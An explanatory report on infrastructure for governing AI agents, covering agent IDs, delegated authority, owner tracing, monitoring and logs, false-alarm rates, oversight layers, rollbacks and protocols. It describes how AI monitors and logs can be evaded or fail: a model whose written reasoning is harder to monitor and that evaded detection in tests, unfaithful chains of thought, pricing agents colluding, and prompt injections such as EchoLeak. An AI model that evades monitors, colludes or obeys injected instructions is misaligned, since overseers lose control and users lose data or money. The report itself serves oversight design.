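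Deployers can't always tell where one instance ends and another begins. If a user reopens a saved chat, the IDs paper suggests keeping the old ID. If the user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each version would get a new ID linked to the original. But if the user pastes the old conversation into a new chat, nothing links the two. To detect this, the deployer would have to compare the user's inputs across chats, which may be too invasive outside high-stakes fields.

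The paper recommends only limited experiments with IDs, in areas such as financial transactions and contact with people. Under this proposal, agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests.

### Linking an agent to a person or company

An ID can be unique without revealing who is responsible for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore connects IDs with identity binding and certification.

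Identity binding means authenticating a legal person, which can be a human or a company, and then linking that person to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. The link does not have to be public, and it can cover several parties, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them.

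Certification provides claims about the agent that other people can check. An auditor might certify which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Someone also has to be able to revoke a certificate, since its claims may stop being true.

The agent ID collects the results in one place. If two companies' agents were negotiating a contract, each could use the other's ID to check that the other agent represents a real company and that an auditor has certified how it handles confidential figures. The ID would not necessarily reveal which employee had started the agent.

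### Delegating a task, step by step

Identity binding shows who is behind an agent, but not what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for tool providers to check both. The method builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar service read their airline bookings.

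The process uses three tokens, which are pieces of data that a tool provider can verify:

1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user. Ordinary logins already use this kind of token.
2. The user registers the agent with the identity provider. The agent's own token contains a unique identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations. A company that supplies agents could handle this step automatically.
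3. The user signs a delegation token that authorises this agent to act for this user. It contains references to the other two tokens, the scope of the agent's authority, and conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the tool provider. The provider verifies the signatures, confirms that the delegation refers to a valid user and a valid agent, checks that it is still in force, and compares the request with the scope.

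The delegation token can refer to the other tokens by their hashes. Any change to a token changes its hash, so a thief cannot simply swap in a different agent.

If the user in the cheesecake example had delegated only grocery purchases of up to $50, an airline that checked the token would have refused to sell the ticket.

Few users will write such limits in a form that a computer can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a plain instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They prefer rules about resources, such as particular files or accounts, because ordinary software can enforce them even if an attacker tricks the model. The user may still miss mistakes in the translation, as most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command.

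A signed delegation could also help settle legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for what a human agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the principal had authorised it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this applies to AI agents. With a delegation token, the outsider could check what the user had actually authorised.

### Paying a bill with a sub-agent

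Suppose Maria wants an agent to pay her June electricity bill. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent read the bill on the electricity company's website and make one payment of up to $150 to the company by Friday.

The agent creates a sub-agent to fetch the bill. Fetching it doesn't require access to Maria's money, so the agent passes on only the permission to read. Under South and colleagues' proposal, the sub-agent replies with its own precise version of the limits, such as "read-only access to the June bill". Maria or the first agent approves this version, and the system keeps a record of it. The electricity company checks the sub-agent's permission and releases the bill, which is for $120.

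The first agent then asks the bank to pay. The bank checks that the user and agent tokens are valid, that Maria signed the delegation, and that the delegation covers a $120 payment to this company. If the bill had been $180, the bank would have refused and the agent would have had to go back to Maria. The bank would also refuse a payment request from the sub-agent, which only has permission to read.

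The handover to the sub-agent is the weakest part of this process. Maria signed a delegation for the first agent, so the electricity company needs proof that the sub-agent's permission derives from hers. *AI Identity*, a survey of the technology by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (April 2026), found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace permission back to the original person. Each handover should narrow the permissions, but services have no shared vocabulary for them, so the company's software may not be able to tell whether "manage billing" is broader than "read invoices". If the first agent approves the sub-agent's limits, an attacker who has hijacked the first agent also controls that approval.

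Setup is also slow, because Maria may have to sign in separately at the bank and the electricity company to authorise the agent. Many organisations are far from adopting any of this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, a service cannot tell from the key which of them acted.

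### Tracing an owner without registration

A careless or malicious operator may never register an agent. Chocron and colleagues propose a method that does not require registration, but it works only when a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts the agent's model. The method links the agent's actions, which the victim can see, to the account using the model, which the vendor can see.

An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive material where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to a scam message. The body notes the time and asks vendors to search their records from shortly before and after for that material. A vendor that finds matching sessions can act against the account or pass the results on for investigation. Because vendors run the search themselves, the authorised body does not see unrelated conversations.

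Exact codes work well if the operator is not trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model, although software that processed web pages sometimes removed codes before they got there. For operators who might alter incoming text, the researchers used combinations of broader features, such as topic and tone. Each feature may be common, but a particular combination is less common within a short period.

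The table gives results for combinations of five features, tested on synthetic conversations, copies of public web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises. In the last column, the operator knew the full list of possible features and tried to remove them.

| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found, informed evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
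| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

False matches are a serious limitation. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active during the search period, a false-match rate of 10.6% would flag about 1,060 of them. With more features and a stricter threshold, the web test wrongly matched 0.23%, or about 23 in 10,000, but found only 76.7% of marked pages. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of candidates for review.

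Evasion was most effective in conversations, which matters because phone and message scams are an obvious use for the method. But it left the operator with a less capable agent. In a separate run of the hacking exercises, removing the features cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

All of these results came from laboratory tests, and none involved searching a real vendor's live records. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Even a correct match leads only to an account, which a criminal may have stolen or opened under a false name.

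### Stripped and stolen identifiers

Anyone who handles an image or document produced by an agent can strip the metadata that identifies the agent, and may be able to remove a watermark as well. This is more of a problem for text and images that people pass around than for requests to a service, because the service can refuse a request that arrives without an ID. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment.

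The IDs paper by Chan and colleagues describes three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and using a genuine ID for a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first and digital signatures against the second. The third, a form of theft, is harder to deal with, but a deployer can cryptographically tie the ID to the particular outputs of one instance. Otsuka and colleagues describe a further defence in which each request needs a fresh signature made with a secret key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it.

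None of this helps if the attacker also steals the key or hijacks the agent while it holds valid credentials. Owners can also lend out their IDs. A stolen ID may be worse than no ID, because it can lead investigators to an innocent user who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### Agents that pass as people

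An agent can avoid showing an ID by using a website as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Chan and colleagues gave two answers to this in their 2024 visibility paper. Websites could use tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from software. Many users would also choose interfaces built for agents anyway, because these were more convenient and reliable than ordinary web pages.

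Both approaches become less effective as agents improve. An agent that can use any web page has less need for a special interface, and one that can imitate human behaviour may pass the tests. The paper also suggests asking for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but it warns that agents might use forged or stolen documents.

Identification is most likely to work at services that already check who their customers are, such as banks. On an open discussion forum, a message without an ID could come from a person or from an agent concealing what it is. The forum could require everyone to prove their identity, but then people would lose privacy because some agents evade identification.

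### Loss of anonymity

Linking an agent to a person can compromise that person's privacy. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas. A long-lasting ID could also let companies track an agent from site to site, as they track people with cookies. If an agent does much of a person's shopping and correspondence, a record of its activity would reveal much of that person's life.

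Authenticated delegation creates a privacy risk because the identity provider may be able to see every service the agent signs in to. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. For example, an agent might prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

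These measures limit what shops and websites learn, but they can't make the user completely anonymous. If an investigator can recover the user's name, an abusive government might force the intermediary to reveal it, and a hacker might steal it. This risk is a good reason to require a link to a legal identity for large payments but not for looking up a recipe.

### What a valid credential leaves open

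A credential can show who an agent acts for, but not how it will behave. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every check and a moment later act outside its instructions, because of a prompt injection or its own mistake.

Suppose Maria's delegation had allowed the agent to pay any household bill up to $150. A criminal emails a false bill for $140, and the agent treats it as genuine. Every token is valid and the amount is within the limit, so the bank pays. A narrower scope would have stopped the payment, but Maria would have had to name each company in advance.

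Some proposals tie the credential more closely to the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe one that includes a hash of the model's parameters in the identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would reveal a swapped model, but an unchanged model can still behave quite differently when it reads a malicious web page. The agent cards in Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, do not solve the problem either, because operators write the cards for their own agents and no third party confirms the contents. A signature on the card shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest operator can sign a false card.

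Delegation still limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do and shows whose agent it was, but someone has to monitor the agent or examine its activity logs to detect the misbehaviour.

### Certifiers that don't check

Independent certification could replace an operator's own claims, but only if the certifier does its job. The infrastructure paper cites two studies of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices. TRUSTe claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies, but a 2014 study by Connolly and colleagues found that it often did not. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

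This is a case of adverse selection. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal that reassures visitors, and it can get one if the certifier does not check. Certificates for agents could have the same problem, because an operator whose agents mishandle data would have a strong reason to buy a certificate of good data handling.

Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and rules that make them disclose their methods. They also want certificates to cover only what a certifier can feasibly establish. An auditor can confirm which tools an agent has access to, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will never break a safety rule. Agents are harder to certify than privacy policies because anyone can read a policy, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and on whatever it encounters while it works.

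## Monitoring agents and keeping records of what they do

Certificates and delegations set limits before an agent starts work. A deployer or tool provider can then track what the agent does through real-time monitoring, in which software checks actions as they happen, or through activity logs that people can search later. Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference in their visibility paper with a messaging app, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message at once without storing it, while a chat log keeps messages for later study.

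The difference matters to customers who worry about trade secrets. By early 2024 some cloud companies had agreed not to log certain customers' use of language models, as long as automated checks for abuse stayed on. Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its version.

### Checking actions as they happen

Deployers have the fullest view of an agent, so they can monitor the most. Tool providers can also check the requests they receive and refuse suspicious ones.

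Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules. Software can flag an agent that uses a forbidden tool, leaks sensitive information or exceeds a usage cap. It can also flag unusual behaviour and actions that would make a later failure more damaging, such as a very large payment or the creation of many sub-agents. Such actions may be harmless, so the deployer could pause the agent and check that the user approved them before letting it continue, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The deployer could also inform the authorities, and the user could ask for a person to review the decision.

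This kind of monitoring misses any harm that nobody can recognise at the time, such as a gradual bias in a hiring agent's choices.

### What an activity log contains

An activity log can be a short summary or a record of everything the agent read and did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers keep complete records by default. The records would include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. They would also cover each part of the scaffolding, such as a filter that should have caught a malicious instruction. Published incident reports would contain only a redacted version, and investigators could ask for the rest.

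A flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why investigators want this much detail. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public notices describe what happened but don't explain why Copilot complied. According to Ezell and colleagues, the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have recognized the difference and complied anyway. These faults might need different fixes, and an outsider would need the logs to tell which one occurred.

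Later papers propose recording more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends a tamper-resistant record of changes to an agent's memory, because manipulated material may disappear before anyone investigates. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) would also log the oversight system's decision on each action and which version of its rules applied. An investigator could then tell whether a monitor had missed an action or the rules had allowed it.

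Even a complete log kept by the deployer leaves gaps. If an agent uses a web browser, the log may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Tool providers have better evidence of the agent's effects on their services, and the user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had.

Logs do not prevent harm by themselves, and people usually read them only in response to a complaint, an audit or a known incident, so they are little help with harms that nobody notices. Researchers can search logs for new kinds of misbehaviour and update the real-time checks to detect them, but that takes time and expertise.

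The deployer may also have deleted the log by then. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for riskier work such as financial decisions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives a minimum of six months. Neither 30 days nor six months would be enough to uncover the hiring agent's bias. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

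However long records of an agent's decisions are stored, they still have to be connected to what happened to people. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link data on how people use AI with data on incidents and wider effects. For instance, if many employers screened applicants with the same few systems, usage data could reveal that one system's bias was affecting a whole industry. Companies may resist, because figures on use by sector or region could show competitors where to find customers.

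### Patterns across many agents

Some harms do not appear in any single agent's record. An agent that moves a client's money quickly may be doing its job, but if thousands do so at once, they could overload a bank's servers or set off a market crash.

Price collusion is harder to recognise because pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement or an instruction to collude. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites studies that associate pricing software with higher margins at German petrol stations and higher rents in the United States. These studies suggest that the problem is more than theoretical, although they concern pricing software in general and an association does not prove collusion.

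Chan and colleagues suggest a monitor that combines data from many agents, uses their identifiers to work out which ones dealt with each other, and raises an alarm when some measure of their joint behaviour passes a threshold. For collusion, the measure could be the correlation between their price movements. But petrol stations also raise prices together when oil becomes more expensive, so the monitor would have to allow for shared costs. Competition authorities already look for suspicious correlations between companies' bids, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026). The paper also describes collusion that a check on price levels alone would miss because it leaves them unchanged.

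If competing shops use different deployers, no deployer has all the data, so a competition authority may have to collect it. An authority that can get only part of the price history will find collusion harder to detect. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that reading the agents' reasoning instead cannot reveal collusion between pricing agents built on language models.

Preventing collusion may be easier. In simulations described in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar language-model agents colluded readily, but collusion broke down when a language-model agent faced a simpler algorithm that learned by trial and error. The paper therefore suggests that policymakers encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. This would take effort because most agents rely on three model families.

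### Letting users see what an agent did

OpenAI's 2023 white paper focused more on what the user can see. Shavit and colleagues call this legibility and propose two ways to provide it.

One is a ledger, a list of the agent's actions that the user can check afterwards. It slows the agent down less than asking for approval does, so it can cover many more actions. It would have shown the purchase of the plane ticket to Japan, but the user could have got the money back only by checking it in time. Shavit and colleagues therefore say that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

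The other is to show the user the agent's reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A user who reads these steps may notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal. Shavit and colleagues also suggest showing users what the agent receives from tools and other agents, which could reveal an attempt to manipulate the agent.

The white paper already acknowledged that written reasoning has limits. The reasoning a model writes down sometimes differs from how it reached its answer, so the text can give false reassurance. An agent may also produce thousands of words for each action, more than most users will read. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards does not solve the problem, because its explanation is likely to be plausible but false.

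### A second AI system as monitor

Because people cannot read everything an agent produces, Shavit and colleagues propose that the deployer or the user set up a second AI system to review the agent's reasoning and actions. This monitor could be a simple classifier or another language model that reasons about what it reads, and it would be much faster and cheaper than a person.

Using an AI model to monitor an agent would add to the cost of running it. If the same model runs the agent and checks all the text it produces, the cost may double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. But recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly, so a smaller model may sometimes be good enough. Shavit and colleagues worry that deployers competing on price will cut back on monitoring.

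The monitor can also fail together with the agent, because an input that makes the agent malfunction may do the same to the monitor that reads it. The harm may then go unnoticed.

Users who know that a company is monitoring their agents may censor themselves, even if the monitoring is only for their benefit. Governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use the same system for central control.

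### How far developers still rely on written reasoning

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo, the accompanying system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". But it describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and treats the model's training as the main one. It also calls for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

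Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do more than what it does in ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company presents this as a sign of better alignment. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker because Astra is also harder to monitor, and some of its misbehaviour may have gone unflagged.

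Researchers had expected written reasoning to become less dependable. In 2025 several OpenAI staff co-wrote a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent its architecture would set. They feared that rivals would extend the architecture until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

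### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that is right 99% of the time can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the agents on one platform take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the platform would need about 105 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

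Catching the remaining five harmful actions would barely change this. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in software that detects intrusions into computer systems. He imagined a small installation that produced a million records a day, 20 of them left by real intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. He expected staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong, even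 if they had time to investigate every alarm. More recently, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

Recent tests of agent monitors found false-alarm rates far above 1%. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could tell which of an agent's decisions the user should be told about. GPT-5.6 Luna, working from raw records, flagged 28% to 88% of the decisions that did not need disclosure, depending on the benchmark. Each benchmark had only 50 such decisions, and they were probably harder to judge than most routine actions, so these rates may not carry over to a working platform.

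Test results can also make a monitor look better than it will be in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' test runs were failures, so almost every alarm was correct. By the paper's calculation, only about 6% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs failed. A monitor can also raise more false alarms when the agent changes. *CURA* (2026) applied its monitor to a stronger agent without adjusting the threshold, and the false-alarm rate tripled.

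A deployer can raise the threshold until its staff can handle the alarms, but then the monitor misses more harmful actions. The deployer could also send every flagged action to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Two monitors built on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Asking users to check the alarms spreads the work across many people but brings back the approval prompts that people tend to accept without reading.

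### Records of an agent are records of its user

Activity logs, like long-lasting IDs, can expose much of a user's life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers. A deployer or government could misuse this concentration for surveillance. Logs may also count as personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

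Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher. A deployer might keep full records of an agent that trades shares and almost none of one that plans meals. This protects most everyday use, but someone has to judge the risk in advance. If fraud began with ordinary emails that the deployer had classed as low-risk, investigators might find no record of how it started.

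Deployers could also share less with outsiders than they store. A regulator might receive only totals, such as the number of payments agents made in a month. It could use these to spot trends, but not to work out what happened in a particular incident. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to protect individuals, makes small counts less reliable, including counts of serious incidents if these are rare.

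De-identified logs let an investigator follow one agent's actions step by step without knowing its user, but they make it harder to connect one person's agents across several companies. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on large traders so that it can add up each trader's trades across accounts and brokers. Removing names also does not guarantee privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had been pseudonymised or aggregated.

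Limits on the number of records an investigator can see would allow only approved searches, or access to particular records for which there is a compelling reason, so that investigators couldn't browse through everyone's activity. These limits work well after a specific complaint, when the investigator knows what to ask for. They work badly for detecting collusion or an unfamiliar kind of failure, which may show up only when many records are compared.

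An independent adjudicator could decide whether an investigator's need is strong enough to justify access to records that identify a user. The adjudicator must understand the technical evidence well enough to judge the request. Approval also takes time, and if a deployer deletes its logs after 30 days, the decision could come too late unless the deployer has to preserve the records in the meantime.

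Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. This would give deployers and governments less control over the decision. But if each user could refuse to share records, the trust would lose them unevenly, because people who use agents for fraud have the strongest reason to refuse. If representatives decided for everyone, the records would be more complete, but some users would have to accept disclosures they opposed.

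## Shared systems for agent interaction, incident reports and undoing actions

Identifiers and logs help people find out what an agent did and who was behind it, but they do less to shape how agents deal with shops, banks and each other. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue that developers can't manage these interactions just by changing agents' behaviour, for instance by training a model to follow instructions more closely. A well-trained agent still has to deal with agents that other companies built differently, and with people who want to know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The paper compares this to roads, which need traffic lights even when people learn to drive well.

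The paper calls these systems agent infrastructure, which are technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world and what effects they have. The term excludes the memory and computing power that an agent needs to run. Agent infrastructure has three functions. The first, attribution, links actions to agents and people through the IDs, identity binding and certificates already described. The second, interaction, covers agent channels, oversight layers, communication protocols and commitment devices. The third, response, covers incident reporting and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

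Chan and colleagues imagine a company in which agents do much of the work. Human managers would use an oversight layer to check the agents for malfunctions. The agents would use a shared protocol to communicate with other companies' agents, and commitment devices to make deals with them. If an agent changed someone's pay by mistake, a rollback would restore the previous amount.

This company could benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks even if no other company had them, but it could use a protocol to reach its suppliers' agents only if the suppliers had adopted it too. Organisations with few resources might therefore start with systems that don't need wide adoption, although Chan and colleagues take no firm position on priorities.

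### Oversight layers

An oversight layer combines a monitor, which flags an agent's actions when somebody should step in, with an interface for stepping in. A person or a trusted automated system can then reject the flagged action or give the agent information it lacks. For example, if an agent is stuck in a loop on a booking site, the user can explain what to do next without restarting the task.

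The layer also records users' decisions. A record of the user's explicit approval could help determine who was responsible for a harmful action, and an insurer could set premiums according to how often reviewers reject an agent's actions. Both uses depend on careful reviewers. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an agent with few rejections may be reliable or may have inattentive users.

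Some products already have oversight layers, such as Claude Code's auto mode and the monitor OpenAI added in 2026 to follow whole sequences of actions. Chan and colleagues expected companies to build such systems voluntarily because the systems make agents more usable, but doubted that the market would provide as much oversight as society needs. Social media companies, for instance, could let users reduce sensationalist content, but this might reduce engagement and advertising revenue. An AI company that profits from its agents' purchases could similarly hesitate to let users restrict them.

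The paper acknowledges that with oversight layers, as with approval prompts and AI monitors, people stop checking and more capable automated reviewers cost more to run.

### Rollbacks

A rollback system needs a way to request that an action be reversed and a way to reverse it. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. For agents, Chan and colleagues cite software that can return a system to a saved state. The operator of a messaging service for agents could also withdraw a message carrying a worm, a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

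A company can restore its own files without anyone's help, but undoing most purchases requires the seller's agreement. In the cheesecake example, the user could get the money back only if the airline agreed to cancel the ticket. A company that adopts rollbacks alone would therefore find them useful mainly for actions within its own systems.

Sellers have reason to resist rollbacks, because frequent cancellations make demand harder to predict and someone has to review the requests. If the benefits of rollbacks outweigh the drawbacks overall, governments can require them. US law, for example, lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit-card charges. Some businesses may also accept rollbacks because they make a deal safer. Two users might let their agents trade on condition that an independent party reverses the transaction if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other.

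Easy rollbacks can make users and developers less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly spending $400, and the user can prevent this with a check that takes $5 worth of their time. The expected loss is $8, so the check is worthwhile. If the seller has to refund every mistake in full, the user no longer has a financial reason to check, and the seller bears the expected loss. If the user has to pay the first $300 of any loss, their expected loss is $6, so the check is worthwhile again.

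Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms including premiums, deductibles and co-payments. A flat premium alone would not give the user a reason to check, because the user would pay the same amount either way.

Nobody can undo a physical injury, so the paper suggests preventing actions that cause one or compensating the victim. Leaked information is also hard to recover, since other copies may exist after one is deleted. Very few of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage study appeared irreversible, so rollbacks could cover a lot of ordinary activity if users notice mistakes in time.

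### Agent channels

An agent channel separates agents' traffic from other traffic to an online service. The service might provide a software interface just for agents, or agents might have their own block of internet addresses. The service can then monitor agents separately, require IDs and apply special rules. If a worm starts spreading between agents, the service can close their channel while people continue to use the website. Hospitals similarly keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks as a precaution.

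A special interface also gives attackers fewer places to hide malicious instructions than an ordinary web page does, but prompt injection is still possible because attackers can put instructions in the text the agent receives.

Agents will use a channel if it works better for them than the ordinary website, so a service could offer faster responses or allow more requests per minute through the channel. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that services had limited time to establish channels, because agents would soon need them less as they got better at using ordinary web pages.

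The paper's examples of interfaces designed for agents include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data that Anthropic released in 2024. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, has since launched an MCP connection that lets agents configure its platform as well as run daily operations, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

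MCP gives agents a separate channel for using a service but doesn't stop them from using the website, so a service that monitors only the agent channel will miss some incidents. The service could monitor or restrict visitors who click faster than people usually do, but an agent could slow down to avoid detection. Ordinary software might also use the agent channel, but according to the paper this is a smaller problem because the channel's rules would apply to that software too.

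### Communication protocols

Agents from different organisations need an addressing system to find each other and a protocol that sets the format of their messages. With these, an agent could warn others about a security flaw, work on a shared project or negotiate how to handle confidential information. Existing services can be awkward for agents because, for example, setting up a Gmail account requires a phone number.

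Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents send each other messages over HTTP, which web browsers also use. Chan and colleagues also describe a method in which agents first agree on a data format in ordinary language, then use that format for the rest of the exchange. This combines the adaptability of language models with the efficiency of structured data.

A protocol becomes more valuable as more organisations adopt it. Ten organisations on one protocol can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. Google recruited large companies as partners for A2A, an advantage that a small developer with a better design might struggle to match. A business can still use a protocol among its own agents without persuading anyone else to join.

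Biometric Update reports that China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which has seven parts and includes a common system for managing agents' identities. If this standard is incompatible with A2A, companies that trade across both networks will need to support two systems or translate between them. Incompatibility can benefit a dominant company. An agent developer could refuse to recognise reputations that agents earned on a rival's system, just as restaurants cannot move their profiles from Yelp to Google.

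Widespread adoption can make a bad design hard to replace. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between internet networks, lets any network claim a route to another without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes, because much of the benefit comes only after many others switch. Chan and colleagues therefore want agent protocols to have a workable method for updates from the start.

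Attackers can abuse a protocol even when it works as intended, by sending spam, using an agent's address to target it with scams, or spreading a worm. Businesses may also design protocols in their own interests. For example, a company that depends on advertising could make it hard for agents to block advertisements from other agents.

Experience with such networks is still limited. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that researchers are continuing to study good practice for multi-agent systems, which is less settled than some other parts of agent risk management.

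### Commitment devices

Two parties may miss a mutually beneficial deal because neither can be sure the other will do its part. A commitment device enforces the terms they agree on. Familiar examples include legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller delivers.

Another is the assurance contract, which the fundraising site Kickstarter uses. People pledge money to a project but pay only if the pledges reach a target. Suppose ten companies would each gain $3,000 from a security tool that costs $10,000 to build. No company would pay for it alone. If each company's agent pledges $1,000, payable only if all ten pledge, each company gains $2,000. If one refuses, no one pays and the tool isn't built, so the company that refused can't use it for free.

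Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might use commitment devices to restrain competition over AI. Future agents that run AI companies could agree not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the others did the same. This would require agents that can negotiate complex agreements, so Chan and colleagues say work on such devices could wait.

An agent can already make simple financial commitments to another agent through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when certain conditions are met. The other agent can read the program before it agrees. Smart contracts work badly when the conditions concern something outside the blockchain, such as the state of a building, because they need a reliable digital source for that information. Financial scandals have also made some consumers distrust blockchains.

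The Legal Context Protocol connects agents to ordinary legal agreements. The American Arbitration Association, which helps businesses settle disputes, introduced it with Integra Ledger and companies including Google and IBM. The protocol lets agents find and verify a transaction's terms, the parties' consent and the procedure for resolving disputes. Biometric Update reports that any organisation with a web server can adopt it, without a blockchain or an intermediary. These details come from the launch announcement, and the list of backers does not show how many businesses use the protocol. The protocol leaves enforcement to arbitrators and courts, so it offers less certainty than escrow, where a third party already holds the money.

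A commitment device can bind people to a bad deal, for example if an agent misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user does not want. Agents may also cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as pricing agents do when they collude. If the device relies on changes to the agent itself, the user may be able to escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

### Reporting incidents

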